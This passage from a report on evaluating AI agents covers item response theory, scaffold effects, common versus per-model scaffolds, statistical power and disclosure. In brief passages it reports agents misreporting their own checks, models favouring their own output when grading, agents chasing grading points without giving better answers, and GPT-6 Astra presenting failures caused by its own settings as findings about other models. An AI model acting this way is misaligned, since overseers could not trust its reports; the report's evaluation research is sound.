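For each domain, the researchers wrote 20 to 106 questions about the facts an agent needs and 20 to 29 about the inferences it has to make. They analysed the answers with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

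P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The *discrimination*, aᵢ, is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose one model has an ability of 1 and another −1.

| Question | a | b | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
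| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Harder | 1 | 2 | 27% | 5% |
| More discriminating | 3 | 0 | 95% | 5% |

An evaluator knows only which answers were right, and uses them to estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that fit them best. A right answer to the third question raises the estimate of a model's ability more than a right answer to the first, because a weak model would rarely get the third question right.

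Ríos-García and colleagues fitted such a formula to only three models, whereas school examiners usually have hundreds of pupils. They therefore had to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from three answers, so the results must depend heavily on their prior assumptions about plausible values. For reasoning about ions, the estimated abilities of the best and worst models differ by more than 5.3 standard units, but this gap is based on 14 versus 6 right answers out of 20.

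### Predicting success from estimated ability

The second stage uses these abilities to predict how often an agent succeeds. In a slightly simplified form,

log-odds of success = baseline + k × knowledge + r × reasoning + scaffold + tool descriptions + environment and scope + task.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. If r is 1, one extra unit of reasoning ability raises an agent's chance of success from 50% to 73%. The tool-description term represents how much documentation the agent received about its tools.

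The researchers then worked out how much each term contributes to the variation in the predictions.

| Source | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | 41.4% |
| Environment and scope | 30.1% |
| Scaffold | 1.5% |
| Length of tool descriptions | 0.1% |

Most of the remainder comes from differences between individual tasks. A separate breakdown in the paper's appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together.

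The label "reasoning ability" is stronger than the evidence for it. For each combination of environment and scope, the formula has three adjustable numbers (k, r and a starting level) to fit the results of three models. Three numbers can reproduce almost any pattern among three models, whatever caused it, although the prior assumptions hold those numbers near common values. If GPT-4o failed in one domain because it wrote bad tool calls, and it also had the lowest reasoning score there, the formula would attribute the failure to reasoning.

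Experts labelled 773 runs by GPT-4o and Claude and found 100 syntax errors in GPT-4o's tool calls with ReAct and 20 with tool calling, compared with 8 and 17 in Claude's. The 41.4% is therefore safer to read as the share of variation associated with the choice of model, as the paper's abstract describes it. But higher reasoning scores predicted more success in every combination of environment and scope, so reasoning probably accounts for some of that share. Estimating how much would take many more models, including some that reason well but handle tools badly.

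### What the scaffold's 1.5% leaves out

The two scaffolds differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. Neither enforces a plan, verifies answers, shortens long conversations or splits up the question. The 1.5% therefore estimates the influence of this difference in syntax, averaged over models, and doesn't cover most of what a scaffold can do.

The average also hides a large effect on one model. The next table shows the average of the paper's task scores, weighting each combination of environment and scope equally.

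| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.6% | 31.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B scored 28 points higher with tool calling than with ReAct, while the other two models scored slightly lower. GPT-4o beat GPT-OSS-120B by 18 points with ReAct but trailed it by 11 with tool calling. Switching from ReAct to tool calling raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0% to 100% on the surface-building tasks and from 0% to 80% on the machine-learning tasks.

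The second-stage formula cannot represent this pattern, because its scaffold term is the same for every model. In the notation of Hardy and colleagues, it includes b(c), the scaffold's general effect, but omits d(m, c), the effect of how well a model suits a scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight versions of the formula. Two let the scaffold's effect vary with the environment or the scope, but none let it vary with the model. Of the variation among the six averages above, 77% is attributable to the model, 5% to the scaffold and 18% to the pairing of the two. These percentages are based on raw scores, not log-odds, so they are not directly comparable with the 41.4% and 1.5%, but they show how much variation a formula can miss when it omits the pairing.

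GPT-OSS-120B's near-zero scores in ReAct are most likely due to a format failure, since the model could do many of the same tasks when it sent its calls another way. The hand-labelled runs do not include this model, so they can't confirm this explanation.

### Why estimates of scaffold influence disagree

Other estimates of the scaffold's influence vary widely. METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and the companies' products, while Qwen3.8-27B's scores in Harness-Bench differed by 39 points between its best and worst scaffolds. These results can all be correct because the studies compared different things.

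One difference between the studies is the range of scaffolds they compared. METR compared general-purpose scaffolds that all gave the model the whole task and let it decide what to do, as did Liu and Han in their study of software repair. Gringras included a scaffold that dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and ComtradeBench's original scaffold made all the important decisions instead of the model. A study will find that scaffolds influence scores more if it includes one that loses part of the task or does the model's work. Adding scaffolds also widens the gap between the best and worst scores, partly by chance.

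The *range of models* matters just as much, because a share of variance depends on everything else that varies. Claude was far ahead of the other two models. Leaving it out of the table above reduces the model's share from 77% to 3% and raises the scaffold's share from 5% to 42%, even though the scaffolds are the same. The pairing of model and scaffold accounts for the other 55%. A study therefore tends to find that the model matters most when it compares a strong model with weak ones, and that the scaffold matters most when its models are closely matched.

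Task difficulty limits how much difference any scaffold can make to a score. All three models scored zero in both scaffolds on the third microscope scope, and Claude scored 100% in both on the surface-building tasks. Between these extremes, the effect of a given improvement in log-odds depends on the starting success rate. A scaffold that multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 raises a 50% success rate to 60%, but raises 5% only to about 7% and 95% to about 97%. Ríos-García and colleagues also chose tasks that ranged from easy to nearly impossible, which increases the share of variance due to the environment and leaves less for other factors.

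The last cause is the *statistic reported*. The following figures all describe the same two scaffolds in the same study.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest change for one model in one domain | 100 points |
| Average change for GPT-OSS-120B | 28 points |
| Average change over the three models | 7 points |
| Scaffold's share of explained variance | 1.5% |

A headline could use any of the four results. The 28 points matter most to someone who plans to use GPT-OSS-120B, while a leaderboard reader needs to know that GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B changed places. The variance share helps neither of them, because it can be small even when one model depends entirely on its scaffold.

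### How the agents handled evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues also examined how the agents reached their answers. They had a language model label each step in a sample of ReAct runs, for example as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence or judgment, and then link the steps that depended on each other. Certain patterns in the links count as good or bad practice. An agent revises a belief after refutation when it proposes a structure, finds evidence against it and proposes another. A test result with no link to any later step counts as ignored evidence.

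Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after it was refuted in 26%. In 53%, they stated at least one hypothesis that they never tested. They used several independent tests on the same hypothesis in only 7%. In one run, the agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, never consulted the list, and guessed. In another, the agent noticed that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three, but submitted it anyway. A scorer that checks only final answers would mark both wrong without identifying these errors.

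The 68% is the share of runs with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If each result has a 5% chance of going unused, a run with 5 results has a 23% chance of being marked, and a run with 20 results has a 64% chance. The labelling rules also treat every tool output as evidence, so an unused message confirming a routine step could count. This may be why the rate was higher in domains with a known procedure (82%) than in those that required hypotheses (60%), where ignoring evidence should do more harm.

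The results for the individual models also make the 68% hard to read as a measure of bad reasoning.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested hypothesis | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revised a belief after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude ignored evidence in the most runs but had by far the best scores. It also tended to make more tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused. Belief revision is a more plausible sign of good reasoning because the three models rank in the same order on it as on their ReAct scores, but three models are too few to establish a relationship. The 26% is also hard to interpret because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The share of refuted hypotheses that agents gave up would be more useful.

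The labelling adds further uncertainty. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test. It worked through each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a link between a result and a much later use of it. It was also instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of. Missing links can make it look as if an agent ignored evidence that it used.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 runs and accepted 95.7% of them. This is good evidence that the labels and links Claude added were mostly right, but much weaker evidence that it found all the links it should have. The experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of judgments, mainly because they accepted nearly everything. After the standard correction for chance, their agreement was close to zero (0.067 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so they seldom rejected the same labels. The paper also gives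 conflicting rates of belief revision, with 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o in the introduction to its appendix on the traces, but 41% and 21% in its detailed results.

The examples show that these failures occurred, and the overall rates suggest they were common in these three models. The rates are imprecise and don't apply to the models of late 2026. The paper concludes that scaffolds alone cannot fix the problem, based partly on an experiment that started new runs from the recorded steps of earlier ones. In the machine-learning domain, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate, but in structure determination, ion identification and synthesis planning, agents improved only when given nearly the whole successful run.

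When the agent started from the late steps of a failed run, its success rate fell to 12% or less in structure determination and ion identification. The researchers take this as a sign that bad reasoning anchors the agent. In the ion task, however, the system repeated every recorded experiment, which may also have used up much of the sample. The experiment also left out kinds of help other than a recorded history, such as a scaffold that makes the agent test a hypothesis before submitting it, or a separate verifier that checks the answer against new evidence, as DeepVerifier does.

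### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmark scores are more useful if they predict how well a model does real research. Epoch AI tested this with tasks from its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored each task against a list of requirements that set out the standards Epoch expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

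The result changed with the next versions. In November, Hong (2026) again tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82%. Yet the two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index that month.

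Two models with the same overall benchmark score can therefore do real work of noticeably different quality. The index may still help predict research work, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were also close on it and tied on Epoch's tasks. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate how well it predicts, and it may separate strong models from weak ones but fail to rank the strongest.

A single scale inevitably hides some differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. If a job draws mostly on one kind of skill, the score for that skill should predict performance better than the overall index.

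The choice of tasks can reverse the models' order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, although they judged it weak at software engineering. Fable 5.2's lead at Epoch is therefore evidence about work like Epoch's, not about professional work in general.

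Chance could account for part of the 17 points. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or 7.5 points, and a 17-point gap would be 2.3 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 35 points, the same gap would be only 1.6 standard errors.

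### What the hand grades leave unexplained

The grades do not show which ability the weaker model lacked. Some of the failures in Epoch's tests were failures of research. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. An evaluator makes the same mistake by blaming a model for a limit in the scaffold. In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

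Other failures concerned presentation. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style but still put too much information in the graphic it designed, while Epoch's own designer produced a simple chart. Following a house style is a matter of compliance, but a cluttered chart can also fail to communicate its finding.

The percentage also doesn't directly measure how close a model is to replacing a person because, as Hong and colleagues point out, models may meet the easier requirements and miss the harder ones. In their tests, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment. An employee who handed in any of the submissions that scored 65% would have had to revise it.

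Under an all-or-nothing score, the two leaders in November would both have scored zero, because neither met the full standard on any task. The Remote Labor Index, a test on freelance projects, uses that kind of score, counting a project only if human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so the rise is not due to the models alone.

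Grading by hand avoids a bias that Hong also found in automatic grading, where models preferred their own output to better human work. But it can't separate reasoning from presentation unless the graders record them separately. Epoch could group its requirements by whether they concern the correctness of the findings, the choice of what to investigate, or the form of the result, and then compare the models on each group. If most of the 17 points came from the first two groups, Fable 5.2 would have a real lead in research. If most came from the third, the index's nearly equal ratings of the two models' research ability might be accurate, though Epoch would still prefer Fable's drafts.

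## One common scaffold or the best scaffold for each model

Two models' scores can differ because one is more capable or because the scaffold suits one of them better. Some researchers want evaluators to run every model in the same scaffold, while others want them to use the scaffold in which each model performs best.

### The case for a common scaffold

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework*, by Zhu and colleagues, argues that comparisons between models need a fixed scaffold and a reproducible environment. This is because a score depends on the prompt, memory, parser and environment as well as the model, and an experimenter can attribute a difference to one component only by holding the others fixed. The paper compares this setup to a wind tunnel, which doesn't reproduce real flight but lets engineers compare two wing shapes in the same air.

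Their proposal leaves tasks and tools to each benchmark and fixes only how the scaffold presents and runs them. They suggest using smolagents as a starting point, numbering its versions, and comparing scores only within the same version. They don't want to standardise products such as Claude Code and Codex, whose developers should keep improving every part.

Both premises are sound, but models still differ in how well they suit a fixed scaffold. These differences are the d term in Hardy and colleagues' model. The wind tunnel analogy leaves them out because wings aren't designed for a particular tunnel. Zhu and colleagues' other comparison, to racing engines in a standard chassis, fits better because a chassis can suit one engine more than another.

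The same rule can also affect models very differently. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the OpenHands scaffold ended any run in which the agent kept repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the new text. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it wrote any code, and the same design passed in two other scaffolds. Repeating a malformed call is a weakness, but a zero on that task is weak evidence about Kimi's ability to design a solution.

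### The case for model-specific scaffolds

The opposing argument begins with the advantage a model gains when a scaffold's tools resemble those it was trained to use. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested small open models, which newer ones have since overtaken, on SWE-bench Verified. Both fine-tuned models below had been trained on runs from the OpenHands scaffold.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
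|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

OpenCode's parser could not read SWE-Lego's tool calls, so most of SWE-Lego's runs there contained no usable action. A leaderboard that used OpenCode would rank SWE-Lego below the model its developers started from, although SWE-Lego did far better than that model in the other three scaffolds. *Orchard* (2026) reports a more extreme case, Scale-SWE, which solves 64.0% of the same benchmark in its own scaffold but produces invalid output in every other scaffold.

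Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the variation between scaffolds to fine-tuning. Their results support this for OpenCode but less clearly for mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego scored 15 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, but the original Qwen3-32B scored 21 points lower. Part of the variation may be because minimal scaffolds are hard for small models to use.

The choice of common scaffold can decide which model ranks higher, as it did in PaperBench. The same happened with much stronger models in *Finding the Right Fit*, which tested them on 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31, but in PI, Claude Opus 5 solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. With each model in its best scaffold, GPT-6 Astra led by 38 to 36, which is too close to separate them.

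Other studies found more stable results. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 long tasks in AI research and development. The models ranked in the same order in Claude Code, OpenCode and their own developers' scaffolds. DeepSeek's report on its own model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), concludes from eight scaffold configurations that the model's abilities transfer well across scaffolds. A common scaffold is therefore more likely to give a misleading ranking when the models are close or when one has learned a narrow set of conventions.

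The last premise, that evaluators can identify each model's best scaffold, is weaker. A developer's own product is not always the best scaffold for its model. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was best for Claude on two of three benchmarks, and Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any. *ClawsBench* (2026) compared four models in their developers' scaffolds and in OpenClaw. Without extra guidance, the developers' scaffolds led by 2 to 29 points. When both had the same task guides and general instructions, the difference was at most 6 points. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from information that a common scaffold could also supply.

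### Tuning and overfitting

Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation", or repeatedly changing the scaffold and keeping whatever raises the score. Some of the changes kept this way help only on the test tasks or raised the score by chance.

Selecting the best result inflates a score even without tuning. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses 1.5 points as a typical standard deviation between repeated runs. If five scaffolds were equally good and their results varied independently by this amount, the best would score about 1.7 points above their average. With twenty scaffolds, the figure would be about 2.8 points, so a developer who tried twenty could gain about a point over a rival who tried five.

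Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, used an automatic method called Meta-Harness to improve a scaffold for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The new version did better on the 100 tasks used for tuning, but on a different benchmark, DeepSWE, the score fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. The researchers break such a change down as

change = (1 − p)r − pq,

where p is the original success rate, r is the share of failures that become successes, and q is the share of successes that become failures. Here r was about 47% and q about 23%, which gives 0.268 × 0.47 − 0.732 × 0.23, or about −4 points. A strong model has more successes to lose, so a change that rescues many failures can still lower its score.

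The fall is weak evidence of overfitting because DeepSWE has only 113 tasks. Even if all three runs of each task were independent, the standard error of the change would be about 3 points. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tuned a scaffold on three system-optimisation tasks. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other system-optimisation tasks, with no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

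A tuned scaffold can also help models it was not tuned for. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) tuned one for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, and scores with five other models or reasoning settings rose by 2.3 to 10.1 points. The changes were therefore not specific to one model. They may still overfit the tasks, because the gains were measured on the same benchmark used for tuning.

The overfitting objection applies to any scaffold tuned on the test tasks, including a common scaffold that its designers refined on the benchmark with one model. Evaluators can reduce the problem by tuning on separate tasks, giving every model the same tuning budget, and freezing the scaffolds before the test.

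### Which question each design answers

| Question | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Which model should replace the one in an existing agent? | Both models in that agent's scaffold |
| Which model does better under the same conditions? | A common scaffold, preferably repeated in a second one |
| How much can the best available agents do? | Each model in a scaffold chosen on separate tasks |
| Which product should a customer buy? | The products as sold |
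| How much does the ranking depend on the scaffold? | Every model in every scaffold |

Epoch AI makes a similar distinction, recommending a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products for assessing the limits of current capability.

Zhang and colleagues' *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts comparisons that use either a fixed, disclosed scaffold or a grid that varies both models and scaffolds. A useful grid needs at least two of each. Their own grid tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs of each combination.

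| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by at most 5. The researchers chose models for their similar scores, so these results don't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models. GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one, but these changes in ranking may be due to chance, because the gaps between models are small for a test of 100 tasks. All three models did best in the full scaffold, so ranking them by their best scores gives the same order as running them all in the full scaffold, but a different order from running them all in either of the others.

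### An experiment to separate capability from compliance

Neither design shows whether a model scored badly because it could not do the research or because it did not follow a rule. An evaluator can test this by changing how strongly the same rule applies. Suppose the tasks are factual research questions, and the rule is to confirm each answer in a second source. The evaluator runs every task under four conditions and a control.

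| Condition | What the prompt says about the rule | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| No prescription | Nothing | Accepts any answer |
| Control | Nothing, but adds neutral text as long as the advice | Accepts any answer |
| Advice | A second source is recommended | Accepts any answer |
| Enforced rule | A second source is required | Rejects the answer until the agent has opened a second source |
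| Graded rule | Leaving out the second source costs two points out of ten | Accepts any answer, but deducts the points |

The last three prompts should also be equally long. The model, tools and budgets stay the same across conditions. The conditions run in random order so that a change in the provider's service doesn't affect only one of them. An extra run without the prescription shows how much the results vary when nothing changes.

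Each run receives two scores. The result score records only whether the answer is correct. The compliance score records whether the agent followed the rule by opening a second source that supports its answer. The compliance score should be based on the tool records, because agents often misreport their own checks.

| Pattern | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Neutral text changes the result score as much as advice does | The longer prompt caused the change, not the rule |
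| Compliance rises but the result score stays the same | Points for the rule reward compliance, not better answers |
| Advice has little effect, but enforcement raises both scores | The procedure helps, but the model doesn't follow it when it is optional |
| Enforcement raises compliance but lowers the result score | The procedure uses effort that the agent needed elsewhere |
| Grading raises compliance more than advice does, with the same result score | The agent is working for the marks without getting more answers right |
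| Compliance is already near 100% without the rule | The model does this anyway, so the test can't show what the procedure adds |

The test can also help explain a gap between two models. If model B trails model A by ten points when the rule is only advice but ties with it when the rule is enforced, the gap probably came from B not following the advice. If B trails by ten points in every condition, this rule doesn't explain the gap. B may be less capable, or another part of the scaffold may suit it badly. Repeating the test in a second scaffold would help distinguish these explanations.

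The experiment shows what the points for a graded rule measure, but it doesn't show whether the rule is relevant. A rule that requires a second source is relevant if an expert would reject an answer without one.

### The number of tasks needed

Because every condition uses the same tasks, a *paired test* can ignore the tasks on which two conditions agree. Let D be the share of tasks on which they disagree and d the difference between their overall success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of tasks is

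n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d².

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, known as *power*. If the conditions disagree on 20% of tasks and differ by 5 points, then

n = (1.96√0.20 + 0.84√0.1975)² / 0.05² ≈ 625.

About 125 of the 625 tasks would have different results, with 78 favouring one condition and 47 the other. The next table uses the same 20% disagreement rate to estimate the smallest difference that common benchmarks could reliably detect with one run per condition.

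| Benchmark | Tasks | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 13.1 points |
| τ-bench, retail | 115 | 11.6 points |
| GAIA, the 165-question set | 165 | 9.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | 4.9 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 4.3 points |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 3.5 points |

Many benchmarks are small. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares models and scaffolds on benchmarks that include sets of 30, 45 and 75 tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates the smallest difference between two agents that a benchmark of n tasks can detect. Even if every task with a different result favors the same agent, an exact test needs at least six such tasks to find a significant difference, so the smallest detectable gap is 6/n. For the 33 tasks of AssistantBench, this is 18.2 percentage points, more than the 15.2-point gap between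 the best and worst agents in the paper's data.

The required number of tasks depends heavily on D, the share of tasks on which the conditions disagree. If D were 10%, about 310 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. D can be even lower on an easy benchmark. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, GLM-5.3 had different results in mini-SWE-agent and Pi on only 36 of 642 tasks. At that rate, the benchmark is large enough to detect a difference of about 2.6 points. A pilot run can be used to estimate D before the main experiment.

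The full experiment needs more than 625 tasks. Testing four differences with a standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the number to about 890. Testing whether a rule affects two models differently takes about 1,250 tasks even without the correction, because it involves comparing two uncertain differences.

Repeated runs can partly make up for a small number of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference if scores vary by 1.5 points between runs. But repeated runs only show whether the agents differ on the tasks tested, and it still takes a large enough sample of tasks to tell whether they would differ on new ones.

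### What a report must disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold behind each score. It complements the validity card, which records the results of a benchmark audit.

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Model access | Exact model version, provider, interface and reasoning setting |
| Prompts | Full text, including automatic reminders and error messages |
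| Tools | Names, descriptions, argument rules and network access |
| Parser and retries | Accepted syntaxes, the response to a malformed call, and when a failed call or run gets another attempt |
| Stopping rule | Who can end the run, and what happens if the agent never submits |
| Budgets | Limits on time, steps, tokens and reply length, with the share of runs that reached each |
| Scorer | Its code or instructions, what it checks, and its error rate on a reviewed sample |
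| Failures by type | Unreadable calls, exhausted budgets, wrong results, broken tasks and scorer errors |
| Selection | How many scaffolds the evaluators tried, and on which tasks |

Seemingly minor details can change a score greatly. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same model and scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In both cases, the scaffold's name alone would not explain the score.

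The comparison of scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows how to disclose a retry rule. The paper states that the agent got one more attempt if a run had not passed and had either reached the 50-minute limit or been stopped by the infrastructure. This rule applied to every combination of model and scaffold. In the benchmark's main results, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the time limit in 78 runs and still passed 65 of them, so reaching a limit should not automatically count as the cause of a failure.

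Classifying failures also reveals faults in the benchmark. Dong and colleagues found seven recorded failures in which the task was impossible or the environment had broken. Together with the 16 valid solutions that checkers had rejected, these brought the share of wrong verdicts in their audit to 15.3%. On AssistantBench, for example, some agents met search-engine errors and CAPTCHAs. In a single success rate, these runs would count as failures of the model.

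Evaluators should also publish the result of every task and the type of any failure. Readers need the individual results to run a paired test, because two overall percentages don't show how often the conditions produced different results on the same task.
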